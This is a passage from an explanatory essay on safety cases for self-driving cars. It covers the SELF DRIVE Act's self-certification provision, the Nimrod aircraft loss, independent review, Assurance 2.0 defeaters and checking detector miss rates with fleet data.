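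The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require a safety case for every automated driving system. According to Smart Cities Dive, the draft let manufacturers certify their own safety cases and barred states from regulating vehicles with a case on file. Brooks (2026), testifying for the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, objected that companies could put vehicles into service without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. A House subcommittee forwarded the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026 (Congress Docket, 2026).

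### A case written to fit the decision

Brooks's objection is about who reviews the safety case. A deeper objection is that the people who write it usually want to conclude that the system is safe. By the time they finish, the company may have spent years on the product and announced a launch date, and almost any set of test results can support a well-written argument. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found this attitude behind the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed that the aircraft's long service record showed it was safe anyway.

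Writing the safety argument early gives some protection. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes developing it alongside the system, so that developers can still change the design if they find gaps in the argument. Setting thresholds before testing also makes them harder to adjust to fit the results. Shahbeigi and colleagues lowered their accuracy requirement partly because of validation results. They may have had good reasons, but a company under pressure to launch could do the same without them.

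Independent review is the usual safeguard, and UL 4600 requires it, but having an independent adviser did not prevent the failures in the Nimrod's safety case. Review works only if the reviewer has the skill to challenge the argument, access to the data and no reason to fear losing the client.

Reviewers can check a safety case more thoroughly if it includes its own weak points. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* uses the Assurance 2.0 method, in which developers record defeaters, or specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the stopped-car branch, one defeater would be "the detector misses some cars in every frame". The developer then has to present evidence against it or accept it as a remaining risk. Recording defeaters makes known ones harder to ignore, but it doesn't help with those nobody thought of.

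Cars in service provide the strongest check because the company can't choose those results. The stopped-car branch implies that the detector misses at most 4.2% of frames and almost never misses 14 in one approach. Software can test this automatically using recorded frames. If the detector first reports a stationary car at 10 metres, the car was almost certainly there at 30 metres too, so the software can count the frames in which the detector missed it. If dangerous runs of misses happen once in 100,000 approaches instead of once in 20 million, the claim is false, even if nobody has crashed.

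More general indicators are less precise. The European Commission tested several on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, gave a random crash a higher risk score than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus on an empty road has nothing close ahead, so the manoeuvre would score as safe. A fleet needs indicators tied to the claims in its safety case, and someone with the authority to take the cars off the road when one of those claims proves wrong.
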